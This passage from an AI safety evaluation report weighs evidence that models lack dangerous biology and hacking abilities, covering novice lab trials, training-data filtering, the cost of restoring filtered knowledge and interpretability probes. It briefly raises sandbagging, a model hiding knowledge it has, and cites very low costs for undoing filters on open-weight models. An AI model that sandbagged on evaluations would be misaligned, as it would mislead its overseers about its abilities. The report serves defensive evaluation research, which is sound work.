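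Counting only completed tasks also hid some progress. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that access helped people get further. On the task with the clearest gain, people with models also succeeded about six days earlier. If a novice with a model would have finished given more time, the eight-week limit makes the models look less helpful than they were.

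The pooled estimate in the last row of the table uses more of the data. It suggests that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an 86% probability that the true effect is positive. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Active Site says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the trial gives it some confidence that there was no large effect.

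Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that might worry safety researchers. The pooled estimate makes an effect of that size very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a doubling, so this trial offers little reassurance to someone who thinks that twice as many capable attackers would be unacceptable.

Comparing the two studies gives a rough estimate of the definition error. Models made novices about 3.5 times as accurate on computer-based tasks and about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a laboratory task. Using the first figure to predict the second would have overestimated it by a factor of about 2.5. The intervals overlap slightly, at around 2.4 to 2.6, so the true gap could be much smaller. The studies also had different participants and measured different kinds of success, so the factor shouldn't be used to convert other test scores into laboratory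 results.

### Wrong tests or weak models

One explanation for the gap is that the computer-based tests measure written knowledge, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and the judgment to notice that an experiment is going wrong. Biologists call this tacit knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, states that the main barrier for untrained people is often skill rather than knowledge.

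Some of what Hong and colleagues observed fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. On the one task where the researchers could analyze the effect of heavier model use, people who used the models more did not do better. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

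The other explanation is that the tests were fine but the models were too weak, so a better model would have helped in the laboratory too. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found support for this in the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks, which researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined. The researchers concentrated on one of the five tasks, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting work at the bench. Participants could make these choices using only a computer, so a language model should be able to help with them.

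In the original analysis, the laboratory work looked like the main obstacle. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so nearly four in five people with the right materials seemed to have failed in the laboratory.

But many people had requested several options at once, and only some were right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. So 31 people had made a mistake that laboratory skill could not fix. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded. If the other 31 had also chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who made the right choices may also have been better at the rest of the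 work. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%.

The transcripts also showed that the models often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem with this task, and its final step was the only one of the 22 steps where the internet-only group did better. Bad advice can be worse than none for novices, who are unlikely to spot the mistake. Similarly, when participants in the computer-based study used models and were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time.

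Wrong advice explains much of the failure on this task, but it can't fully explain why the two studies differ. Both used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. These models produced a large gain on the computer-based tests but no clear gain in the laboratory, so the two settings must have required partly different things.

The two explanations also overlap. In early 2025, according to METR (2026), o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Yet models of that generation often gave novices the wrong answer to a question that required no laboratory work. The models were too weak at something that the virology test had left out or presented in a much easier form. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language and included the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know which details matter or what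 to ask next. This mismatch between the test and real use is also definition error, even if it has nothing to do with tacit knowledge.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that a lack of laboratory experience is a poor defense, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills. One result from Active Site's trial supports this. On the task with the clearest gain, more than half of the novices succeeded using only the internet, although the researchers had expected the task to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. But very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence. The barrier seems real, but it is higher for some tasks than for others, and experts are not very good at predicting which.

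Earlier results on written tasks are another reason not to treat the laboratory result as permanent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that an OpenAI experiment with 100 participants found at most a mild, statistically insignificant uplift from GPT-4, and that a RAND exercise found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. A developer who had concluded from these results that models don't help with written tasks would have been wrong by 2025, when Zhang and colleagues found a large effect. Laboratory uplift could show the same increase at a later date.

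### Evidence on newer models

Participants in both trials used models from mid-2025. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so neither trial tested the models that people use in late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested newer models on the kind of question that had misled the novices, and found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written questions much better. Because both problems had held the novices back, the researchers suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it is based on another computer-based test. Better advice would remove one obstacle, but a laboratory trial would be needed to show how many people could then overcome the next.

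Some companies have begun to collect such evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says the company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. For Beam itself, Reflection ran a small trial in which novices only wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, and graders scored the plans on 14 points. The company acknowledges that the trial could not measure laboratory skill or show whether the plans would work.

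The Beam trial also used an unusual definition of uplift. Reflection compared novices who used Beam with novices who used Kimi K3, another company's model, and found that Beam gave less help. This is relevant to whether releasing Beam makes the world more dangerous, but it doesn't show that Beam is unable to help, since both models could be dangerous even if Beam is slightly less so. If every developer compared its new model with the strongest one already available, each could report little or no uplift while the help available to an attacker kept growing.

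OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November, aims to make computer-based tests more realistic with 100 tasks in which models interpret raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI says earlier tests used charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday work includes failed experiments and conflicting observations. Tests like this should narrow the gap between test results and practice, but they still measure what a model can work out from data, not what a beginner would do with the answer.

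Trained scientists seem to notice a similar gap. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Since these researchers already have the skills that novices lack, inexperience can't be the only reason for the gap.

### How closely a proxy should follow its target

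Vaccaro and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding whether a proxy task is good enough. They describe each task by 18 features, such as its complexity, the expertise it requires and how much biology or programming it involves. A formula turns the features of two tasks into a similarity score. Researchers then collect many pairs of proxy and target tasks and measure the uplift on both. If the two sets of results are sufficiently correlated, the proxies are acceptable. They then fit a curve that predicts from the similarity score alone whether a new proxy would be acceptable.

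Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25, based on standards for predictive validity in behavioral science. This is a very weak requirement. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so a proxy that just passes explains only about 6% of the variance in uplift on the target tasks.

Suppose that uplift on both the proxy task and the target task follows a bell curve, and that the correlation between them is 0.25. If uplift on the proxy is below average, there is still a 42% chance that uplift on the target is above average, compared with 50% for a useless proxy. A weak predictor can be worth having when an employer selects hundreds of applicants, because the small advantage adds up and no single mistake is disastrous. A developer deciding whether to release one powerful model makes only one such decision, and a mistake could be disastrous.

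Vaccaro and colleagues are inconsistent about the figure. The main text of their paper requires a proxy that explains more than 25% of the variance in new data, which in the simple case corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. At this stricter threshold, 75% of the variance is unexplained, and the chance of a wrong answer in the example falls from 42% to 33%. They present the procedure as an illustration that other researchers should refine, so the particular numbers matter less than some features of the method.

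A correlation shows only whether two quantities rise and fall together. If uplift on the target were always three times the uplift on the proxy, the correlation would be perfect, but a cut-off chosen on the proxy's scale could be far too high. The proposed correlation is also calculated across pairs of different tasks, whereas a developer has one proxy and one target and needs to know whether models that do badly on the proxy also give little help with the target.

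The procedure requires researchers to measure uplift on the target task as well, which they can't do when the target is a biological weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first establishing that proxies work for similar, safe tasks and then extending the results to more distant ones. Researchers would still have to rely on the prediction curve for targets they can't test. With the paper's illustrative values, a proxy with a similarity score of 0.78 has an 88% chance of being valid. But the same formula gives a 68% chance to a proxy with a similarity of zero, so real data would have to produce a much steeper curve before anyone could rely on it.

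Still, the basic idea is sound, and Active Site's trial shows how researchers could apply it. They could give the same people and models both a computer-based test and harmless laboratory tasks, repeat this with models of different strengths, and see whether the test results predict the laboratory results. This would be expensive and slow, but researchers could then measure the relationship instead of assuming it.

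### Errors that make a model look safe

The gap between a convenient measure and the result that matters also appears outside biology. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, so using coding activity as a proxy for finished software would have greatly overestimated the effect. This is probably because a release also depends on work such as planning, review and testing, which may not speed up when people write code faster. The 180% is the top of a range, so the usual gap may be smaller.

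In both this finding and the biology trials, the convenient measure exaggerated the effect. An error in that direction doesn't weaken an inability argument; only a test that understates the danger does. If a model fails a test that exaggerates danger, it is probably at least as safe as it looks. The developer may pay for unnecessary safeguards or withhold a useful product, but it hasn't wrongly called a dangerous model safe.

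Computer-based tests seem to exaggerate uplift on average, but they can still miss particular kinds of danger, so they are not necessarily a cautious choice. Novices in the laboratory trial found videos more useful than any model. A future model that used a camera to spot and correct a beginner's mistakes as they happened might help a lot in the laboratory without scoring any better on written virology questions, and a threshold based on those questions would not detect the change.

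Tests with human participants can also understate what a model makes possible. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports limited evidence of uplift from a randomized trial in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, about half of them with models such as OpenAI's GPT-5. But the molecular biology test shows that a model can score much lower when a novice uses it than when it does the task alone. A developer who tested only assisted novices could miss a model that is more dangerous on its own.

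Both biology trials tested only novices. A trained biologist can recognize wrong advice and ask better questions, so the mistakes that stopped many novices might delay an expert by only an afternoon. The lack of a clear effect among novices is therefore weak evidence about a threshold like Anthropic's CB-2.

To know how often tests understate danger, researchers would need to estimate the miss rate, the probability that a model is dangerous although it is truly below the defined threshold. They can't estimate it from the two biology trials, because inability arguments are about models that do badly on the computer-based tests. Both trials used the leading models of their time, which did well on those tests. The most relevant experiment would give novices, and preferably experts too, a model below the threshold and measure whether it helps them in the laboratory.

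## Evidence from training data

Trials with novices are slow and expensive, and their results become less relevant with each new generation of models. A developer can try to avoid them by arguing from a model's training data instead of its behavior. Language models learn from the text they train on, so a model should be unable to help with a dangerous subject if its developer removed everything about that subject from the text. Such evidence would also help rule out sandbagging, because the model would have no knowledge of the subject to hide.

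The full argument has five steps:

1. Define the dangerous material.
2. Build a filter that finds it in the training data.
3. Train the model on what is left.
4. Show that the model lacks the ability.
5. Show that restoring the ability would be costly.

The fifth step matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further. The first three steps are about data, but the fourth and fifth require the developer to test the model, so the developer must define the dangerous ability as well as the dangerous material.

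The idea that a model can't do what its training data never covered is more plausible for some abilities than others. Someone who knows how to multiply can work out 17 × 24 without having seen it before, but they can't work out a phone number they have never seen, however clever they are. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect filtering training data to work for precise scientific facts, which appear in only a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language.

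### The WMDP benchmark

O'Brien and colleagues took their definition of dangerous material from WMDP-Bio, the biology part of an existing test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. WMDP-Bio consists of four-option multiple-choice questions written by subject-matter experts. The questions test "proxy" knowledge, which is harmless in itself but closely related to knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

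The questions fall into six categories: virology with both peaceful and harmful uses, bioweapons and bioterrorism, genetic engineering of viruses, pathogens altered to be more dangerous, viruses used to carry genes into cells, and "expanding access". Most of these categories concern viruses, so a team more worried about bacteria or toxins would probably have chosen different ones. The benchmark comes with 24,453 documents on the same subjects, which researchers use to study how to make models forget those subjects.

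O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a model can beat chance without knowing any biology. They therefore made two harder versions. The first keeps only the 868 questions that three other language models couldn't answer from the choices alone. The second is a fill-in test with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusted for length.

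### A model that never read about biothreats

*Deep Ignorance*, a paper from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, describes a two-stage filter for training data. The first stage flagged any document containing two or more key terms that a language model had extracted from the WMDP-Bio documents. It flagged about 8.4% of documents in the main training stage. The second stage used a small text classifier, trained partly on expert-labeled examples, to determine whether each flagged document was really about the unwanted subjects.

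In the stricter version of the experiment, the researchers removed every suspect document. In the milder version, they did the same for most of the training but used the classifier in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there from 9.4% to 5%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, which is too little to justify leaving it out.

They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The filtered models did no better than chance on the fill-in test. They also scored below the unfiltered model on the harder multiple-choice test, although methods that suppress knowledge by editing a finished model lowered scores slightly more. The filtered models showed no overall loss in other subjects.

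The filtered models substantially resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them on biothreat-related text, for up to 10,000 training steps and about 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within several hundred steps. Training on unrelated text also left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid the edits to finished models.

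This is good evidence against one kind of measurement error, in which the knowledge is present but hidden, because training on the subject should have brought hidden knowledge out quickly. However, the evidence covers only fairly weak models. To save computing power, the researchers stopped training once the models could reach 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test, only four points above the result of always picking the longest answer. A much stronger model might work out more of what the filter had removed.

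The experiment offers far less protection against a definition error. The researchers took the word list from the WMDP-Bio documents and the test questions from the WMDP-Bio benchmark, then used the same documents when they tried to restore the knowledge. If the benchmark omits a dangerous subject, the word list may miss it, and the tests can't show that the model still knows it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they used the benchmark as their target and didn't try to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable abilities.

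The filter could protect against some dangers that nobody listed. The researchers deliberately removed too much rather than too little, and the documents they removed must have covered many subjects that the questions don't. But every check used WMDP-Bio material, so the experiment doesn't show how large this extra protection is.

A higher score after further training also doesn't always mean that dangerous knowledge has returned. In the same paper, the researchers added false information about biothreats to the training data, expecting it to confuse the model, but it often raised the scores of filtered models instead. They suspect that the biology-themed text made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

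### Filtering by organism

Developers of specialized biology models have a simpler way to define what to remove, because these models learn from gene or protein sequences, and public databases already record which organism each sequence comes from. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Biologists had classified viruses by host long before anyone tested an AI model for dangerous abilities, so this definition doesn't depend on a benchmark.

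*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) describes an earlier study in which Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on excluded genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. But no version of Evo 2 had been trained on all the data from the start, so nobody could tell how much ability the exclusion had removed or how much of it the extra training had restored.

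Maiwald and colleagues, whose study appeared in October, avoided this problem by training both versions themselves. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They also compared several filters. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, while the widest removed all viral proteins and any close relatives found in other organisms.

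They tested the models on three tasks: filling in hidden parts of a protein sequence, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which parts of a folded protein touch. For viral proteins, filtering made the models worse at the first task, but only the larger models got worse at the other two. Performance on other proteins hardly changed, though models of some sizes improved slightly on the third task.

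The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also grew with size. The researchers measured the correlation between each model's ranking of mutations in viral proteins and the ranking from laboratory data. From the smallest model to the largest, this correlation rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with a filter that removed all viral proteins.

This result is more encouraging for filtering than for an inability argument. Filtering held larger models back more, but the filtered models still improved as they grew, gaining about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, without seeing any proteins labeled as viral. An inability argument depends on the ability being low in absolute terms. A large filtered model could trail its unfiltered counterpart by more than a small filtered model does and still be more dangerous than the small one.

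The researchers also removed only some viral families from the training data of the model with 650 million parameters. The model became worse at those families but changed little on the rest. This precision helps a developer keep a model good at harmless biology, but it also means that the filter offers little protection against a dangerous family missing from the list of families to remove.

### Recovery cost as a measure

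Recovery cost is the amount of computing needed to bring a filtered model back to the level of an unfiltered one. It is an appealing measure for open-weight models because it describes what an outsider would have to do to undo the filtering, rather than how the model behaves when tested. Maiwald and colleagues measured it by training the filtered models on the sequences left out of their original training data. The table gives the results in exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations).

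| Parameters | Filling in viral sequences | Predicting effects of viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | 4.8 to 7.1 |

Even the most expensive recovery would cost less than $80 in rented computing time. It took at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the roughly 315 billion in the original training. The data analyst in the cyberattack template of Goemans and colleagues has a budget of $1,000, so an attacker with a similar budget and the necessary skill could easily afford this. Only one person would have to pay, because anyone who restores an open-weight model can share the result.

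The effort needed to restore the ability rises steeply with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. This is possible, but they trained each model only once and used a single design, so extending the trend to models hundreds of times larger would be risky. They also tried only one way of restoring the ability. Another way may take less effort, in which case their figures are too high.

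For language models, computing may not be the main expense. O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part could be collecting good training data, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Protein sequences are mostly public, so this is hardly an obstacle for protein models. A developer who reports only the computing cost could therefore make a filter look much weaker or much stronger than it is, depending on how easily an attacker could find the data.

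Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing. But they base this figure on the 10,000 steps of training that O'Brien and colleagues report their models resisted, so it is better understood as the cost of the longest attempt so far than the cost of a successful one. Still, O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much, and that somebody able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands.

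Recovery cost has the unusual advantage that it can be measured without deciding how much ability is dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues count a model as recovered when it performs as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. For the same reason, the measure doesn't show whether either model is dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues say that their tests are proxies and that no benchmark yet connects scores like these to biological risk. A developer also has to decide what recovery cost is high enough, which depends on the attackers in the threat model.

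### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October the Chinese company Moonshot AI filtered the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the ability to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Before releasing the weights, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

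Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test in which the model had to break into real software by using recently published flaws. The results, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives them, were:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
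| Similar version of K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

Moonshot doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, by taking out the security material, but this didn't come close to making the model unable to hack. The version that kept this material scored 57 points higher than K3, and the released version scored 48 points higher, so more than four fifths of the improvement remained.

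Hacking probably depends more on general skills than on memorized facts. A model that reads code well and can plan a long series of steps has most of what it needs to exploit a flaw, and Moonshot AI had good reason to keep those skills. The model may instead have kept security knowledge from K3's original training, since Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training on top. In that case, the result is weaker evidence about models that never saw such material.

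If a developer had truthfully announced only that it had removed cyberattack material from the training data, many readers would have concluded that the model was bad at cyberattacks. Only the test showed that it could still solve four tasks in five. The removal might have had a larger or smaller effect on a different test. Moonshot gave the model the software's source code and a short hint, so the model needed less knowledge of its own than it would have needed to find the flaws unaided.

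Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models, but it doesn't argue that the model is unable to cause harm. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard loosens whenever the best models improve, a weakness it shares with Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3.

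### What the filters borrow from tests

The three questions from the start of the report have different answers for different filters.

| | Target | Calibration | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance | WMDP-Bio documents | Key terms from those documents and expert labels | Chance-level score on WMDP-Bio questions |
| Protein models | Biological classification of viruses | Database labels and similarity between proteins | Score of an unfiltered model of the same size |
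| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Security-related data and tasks | Moonshot's judgment of what counts as security-related | Staying behind the best closed models |

The claim that every line of evidence relies on the same test tasks to define danger is true of *Deep Ignorance* but not of training-data evidence in general. A developer who excludes viral sequences from the training data based on which hosts the viruses infect doesn't need WMDP-Bio to build that filter, so a mistake in the benchmark wouldn't change which sequences are excluded.

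A mistake in the threat model, however, could affect both the filter and the test. Suppose a developer believes that attackers would need advanced knowledge of viruses, removes all of it from the training data, and then tests the model on advanced virology. If Jia and colleagues are right that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills, the filter and the test would both miss that route. This could happen even if the filter used a list of viruses from the 1970s and the test was new, because both would rest on the same belief about the attacker.

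### Does an exclusion need a test?

A defender of this part of the argument can reply that the fourth and fifth steps are unnecessary. An auditor can check whether a set of sequences was in the training data without querying the model, and because this is a fact about the past, the answer doesn't change when new tests are adopted. On this view, the exclusion is like GPT-2's inability to process audio, which nobody needs a test to confirm.

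The reply is strongest for narrow biology models, because public databases make it fairly clear which sequences belong to the excluded group. It is much weaker for models trained on ordinary text. A text filter's record lists the documents the developer removed, but not the dangerous documents that the filter missed because they used none of the key terms. To estimate how many of these remain in the training data, someone has to label a sample, which again requires defining what counts as dangerous.

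Even a perfect record of the training data shows only what the model was trained on. To conclude that the model lacks a capability, the developer must also assume that the capability can't come from anywhere else, when it can come from at least three other sources.

First, a filtered model can gain ability from permitted material. Besides the gains from size, Maiwald and colleagues found that further training on non-viral data alone made their largest filtered model better at predicting viral mutations. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of laboratory data and 33% on another. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one was still behind. These figures show that a model can't be assumed to lack an ability because the relevant data was left out of its training, as the Kimi result also suggests. They don't suggest that filtering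 is useless.

A model with internet access can also look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues argue in a footnote that this may add little danger, because a person could use the search tool directly. The study by Zhang and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this. Novices in it did much better with models than with only the internet, so being able to find information is not the same as being able to use it. However, the training data for those models had not been filtered as in *Deep Ignorance*, and a filtered model might be worse at helping people use what it finds.

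Finally, a user can put the missing text into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract that contained the answer. Some methods of editing a finished model prevented this, but no combination of defenses held when the researchers both supplied the text and trained the model further. Prompts can also hold far more than an abstract. AsiaOne reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several long books.

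For a closed model, this last weakness can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep sensitive documents out of the training data and supply them only to users it trusts. The safety argument would then depend on controlling access to the documents rather than on the model's inability.

O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions in this experiment to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. Answering them correctly shows that the model can understand the abstract, but turning a whole paper into a plan that works may be much harder. Filtering the training data might still make that task substantially harder for the model, if understanding the paper takes background knowledge that the filter also removed. Only a test of that task could show whether it does, so the defender's reply doesn't remove the need for testing.

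If experts later realize that they overlooked a dangerous subject, a developer who has kept the training data can search it for that subject, even if the original filter and tests ignored it. Old test scores can't be used this way because they cover only what was tested at the time. If the search finds nothing, the developer has new evidence that doesn't depend on the old definition, and if it finds relevant material, the developer knows that the original argument had a gap.

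Outsiders can rarely make this check. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed leading developers' public statements and found that several developers mentioned filtering harmful content from training data. None of them gave precise details of what they removed, how much, how they removed it, or how they checked that the filter worked.

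## Evidence from the model's internals

Besides reviewing training records and testing a model's behavior, researchers can examine the network itself, an approach called interpretability. Interpretability could support an inability argument if it showed that the network lacks the knowledge or computation needed for the harm.

People are still far from that level of understanding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. This gap weakens claims that a model lacks some knowledge more than claims that it has it. Researchers can show that a network holds a piece of knowledge by finding it once, but to show that it doesn't, they have to rule out every form in which the network might store it and every way the network might work it out from other information.

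### A probe for hazardous biology

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. If the probe can predict a property of the text from these numbers, the activations contain information about that property.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model lacks hazardous knowledge of biology. The developer could build a probe from WMDP-Bio, the benchmark behind the *Deep Ignorance* filter:

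1. Pair each question with its correct answer, and separately with a wrong one.
2. Run the model on every pair and record the activations at one layer of the network.
3. Label each recording "right" or "wrong" from the benchmark's answer key.
4. Train the probe on most of the questions.
5. Check whether it can tell right from wrong on the rest.

If the model has the knowledge, its activations may differ between right and wrong answers even when it refuses to answer or deliberately picks a wrong option. If a probe trained to detect this difference does no better than chance, the developer might present this null result as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

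The null result shows only that this probe found no trace of the knowledge these questions test. That knowledge could be in another layer or in a form too complicated for the probe, or the probe may have had too few examples to learn from. The developer can reduce these measurement errors by testing more layers, adding examples and trying other kinds of probe. None of this helps if the questions leave out a dangerous kind of knowledge, because the answer key defines what the probe looks for.

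The value of a null result also depends on how often the probe detects the ability in models that have it. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, and the probe gives a false alarm for 10% of models without it. If the probe detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it, a null result lowers the chance to 18%. If it detects only 40% of them, the chance falls only to 40%. To estimate the detection rate, the developer needs some models that definitely have the ability, and developers usually identify those with a behavioral test. So even a carefully validated probe can depend on the behavioral test for both its labels and its estimated detection rate.

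Labels for training a probe don't have to come from a benchmark's answer key. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) trains its probes for biological and chemical misuse on synthetic examples, generated with a version of Anthropic's Sonnet 4 trained only to be helpful. Someone still had to decide what counts as misuse. The probes are also designed to detect harmful intent in a conversation, and a model can recognize a harmful request without being able to fulfill it.

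### Control tasks

A probe can also seem to find knowledge that the model doesn't have. The longest answer to a WMDP-Bio question is often the right one, so a probe might beat chance just by detecting length.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this kind of mistake. They studied probes that predicted a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. They reasoned that the language model can't have learned these random assignments, so a probe can only succeed by memorizing them.

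| Probe | Real task | Control task | Difference ("selectivity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score equally well on the real task. But the small neural network can memorize almost any assignment, so its high score is much weaker evidence about the language model.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this method's assumption that activations can't contain the information needed for a random task. One probe in the paper scored 74.5% on a control task of this sort, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although a different check had suggested the opposite.

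Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will help it solve a task when copied into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well by learning only where a state came from. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer could test the biology probe in a similar way by shuffling labels among answers of the same length.

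For an inability argument, though, the more serious error is missing knowledge the model has, and control tasks mostly catch probes that report knowledge it lacks. The usual remedy for those false positives, a simpler probe, can make misses more likely. Simple probes give more trustworthy positive results, but they are more likely to miss knowledge that the network stores in a complicated way. Very powerful probes have a different problem. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations preserve all the information in the text, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Such a probe would appear to find the knowledge in every model, including those that lack it.

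### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels while it learns. It is a second, smaller network that splits activations into parts that people can interpret more easily. Researchers typically use one as follows:

1. They run the model on a large amount of ordinary text and record its activations.
2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each recording from a few "features", which it selects from a list of thousands or even a million.
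3. People, or another language model, read the passages in which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "mentions of living rooms".
4. They choose the features that matter for their question.

The fourth step is the first to involve the dangerous ability. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) chose features that were often active on WMDP's bioweapons text but rarely on Wikipedia text. The target therefore came from WMDP again, although the features had come from ordinary web text.

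Researchers can choose features without such examples. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) searched an existing list of feature labels for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and took the top 20 results for each. The biology features had descriptions such as "cellular functions" and "genetics", which are relevant to biological weapons, but a model also needs these features to help students with their homework. Replacing the benchmark with a single search word makes the selection more independent, but the word gives very little information about danger.

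Autoencoder features might still be useful if they made detection more reliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a newspaper headline had appeared on the front page. For each task, they chose the best of five standard methods using one set of data, then measured its performance on another. They repeated this with probes based on autoencoder features added to the options. They chose a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding these probes also gave no average gain when training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabeled.

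This is fairly strong evidence against using features as a better detector for something researchers can already label. But the main reason to use autoencoders in an inability argument is that they might reveal something nobody thought to label. The experiment couldn't test that because all 113 tasks came with labels.

A missing feature is also poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Barez and colleagues list instability as a known problem of sparse autoencoders, because repeating the same training from a different random start can produce different features. So if one autoencoder has no feature for a dangerous subject, another trained on the same model might have one.

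### Removing knowledge by editing internals

A developer could try to remove a model's dangerous knowledge, rather than check whether it is already absent, by finding the features behind that knowledge and suppressing them. Farrell and colleagues tried this on two small Google models. The first answered 44% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, but it got only 172 of the 1,273 (13.5%) right in all 24 possible orders of the answers. They measured removal only on questions that a model got right in every order, because it might have guessed the answers to the others.

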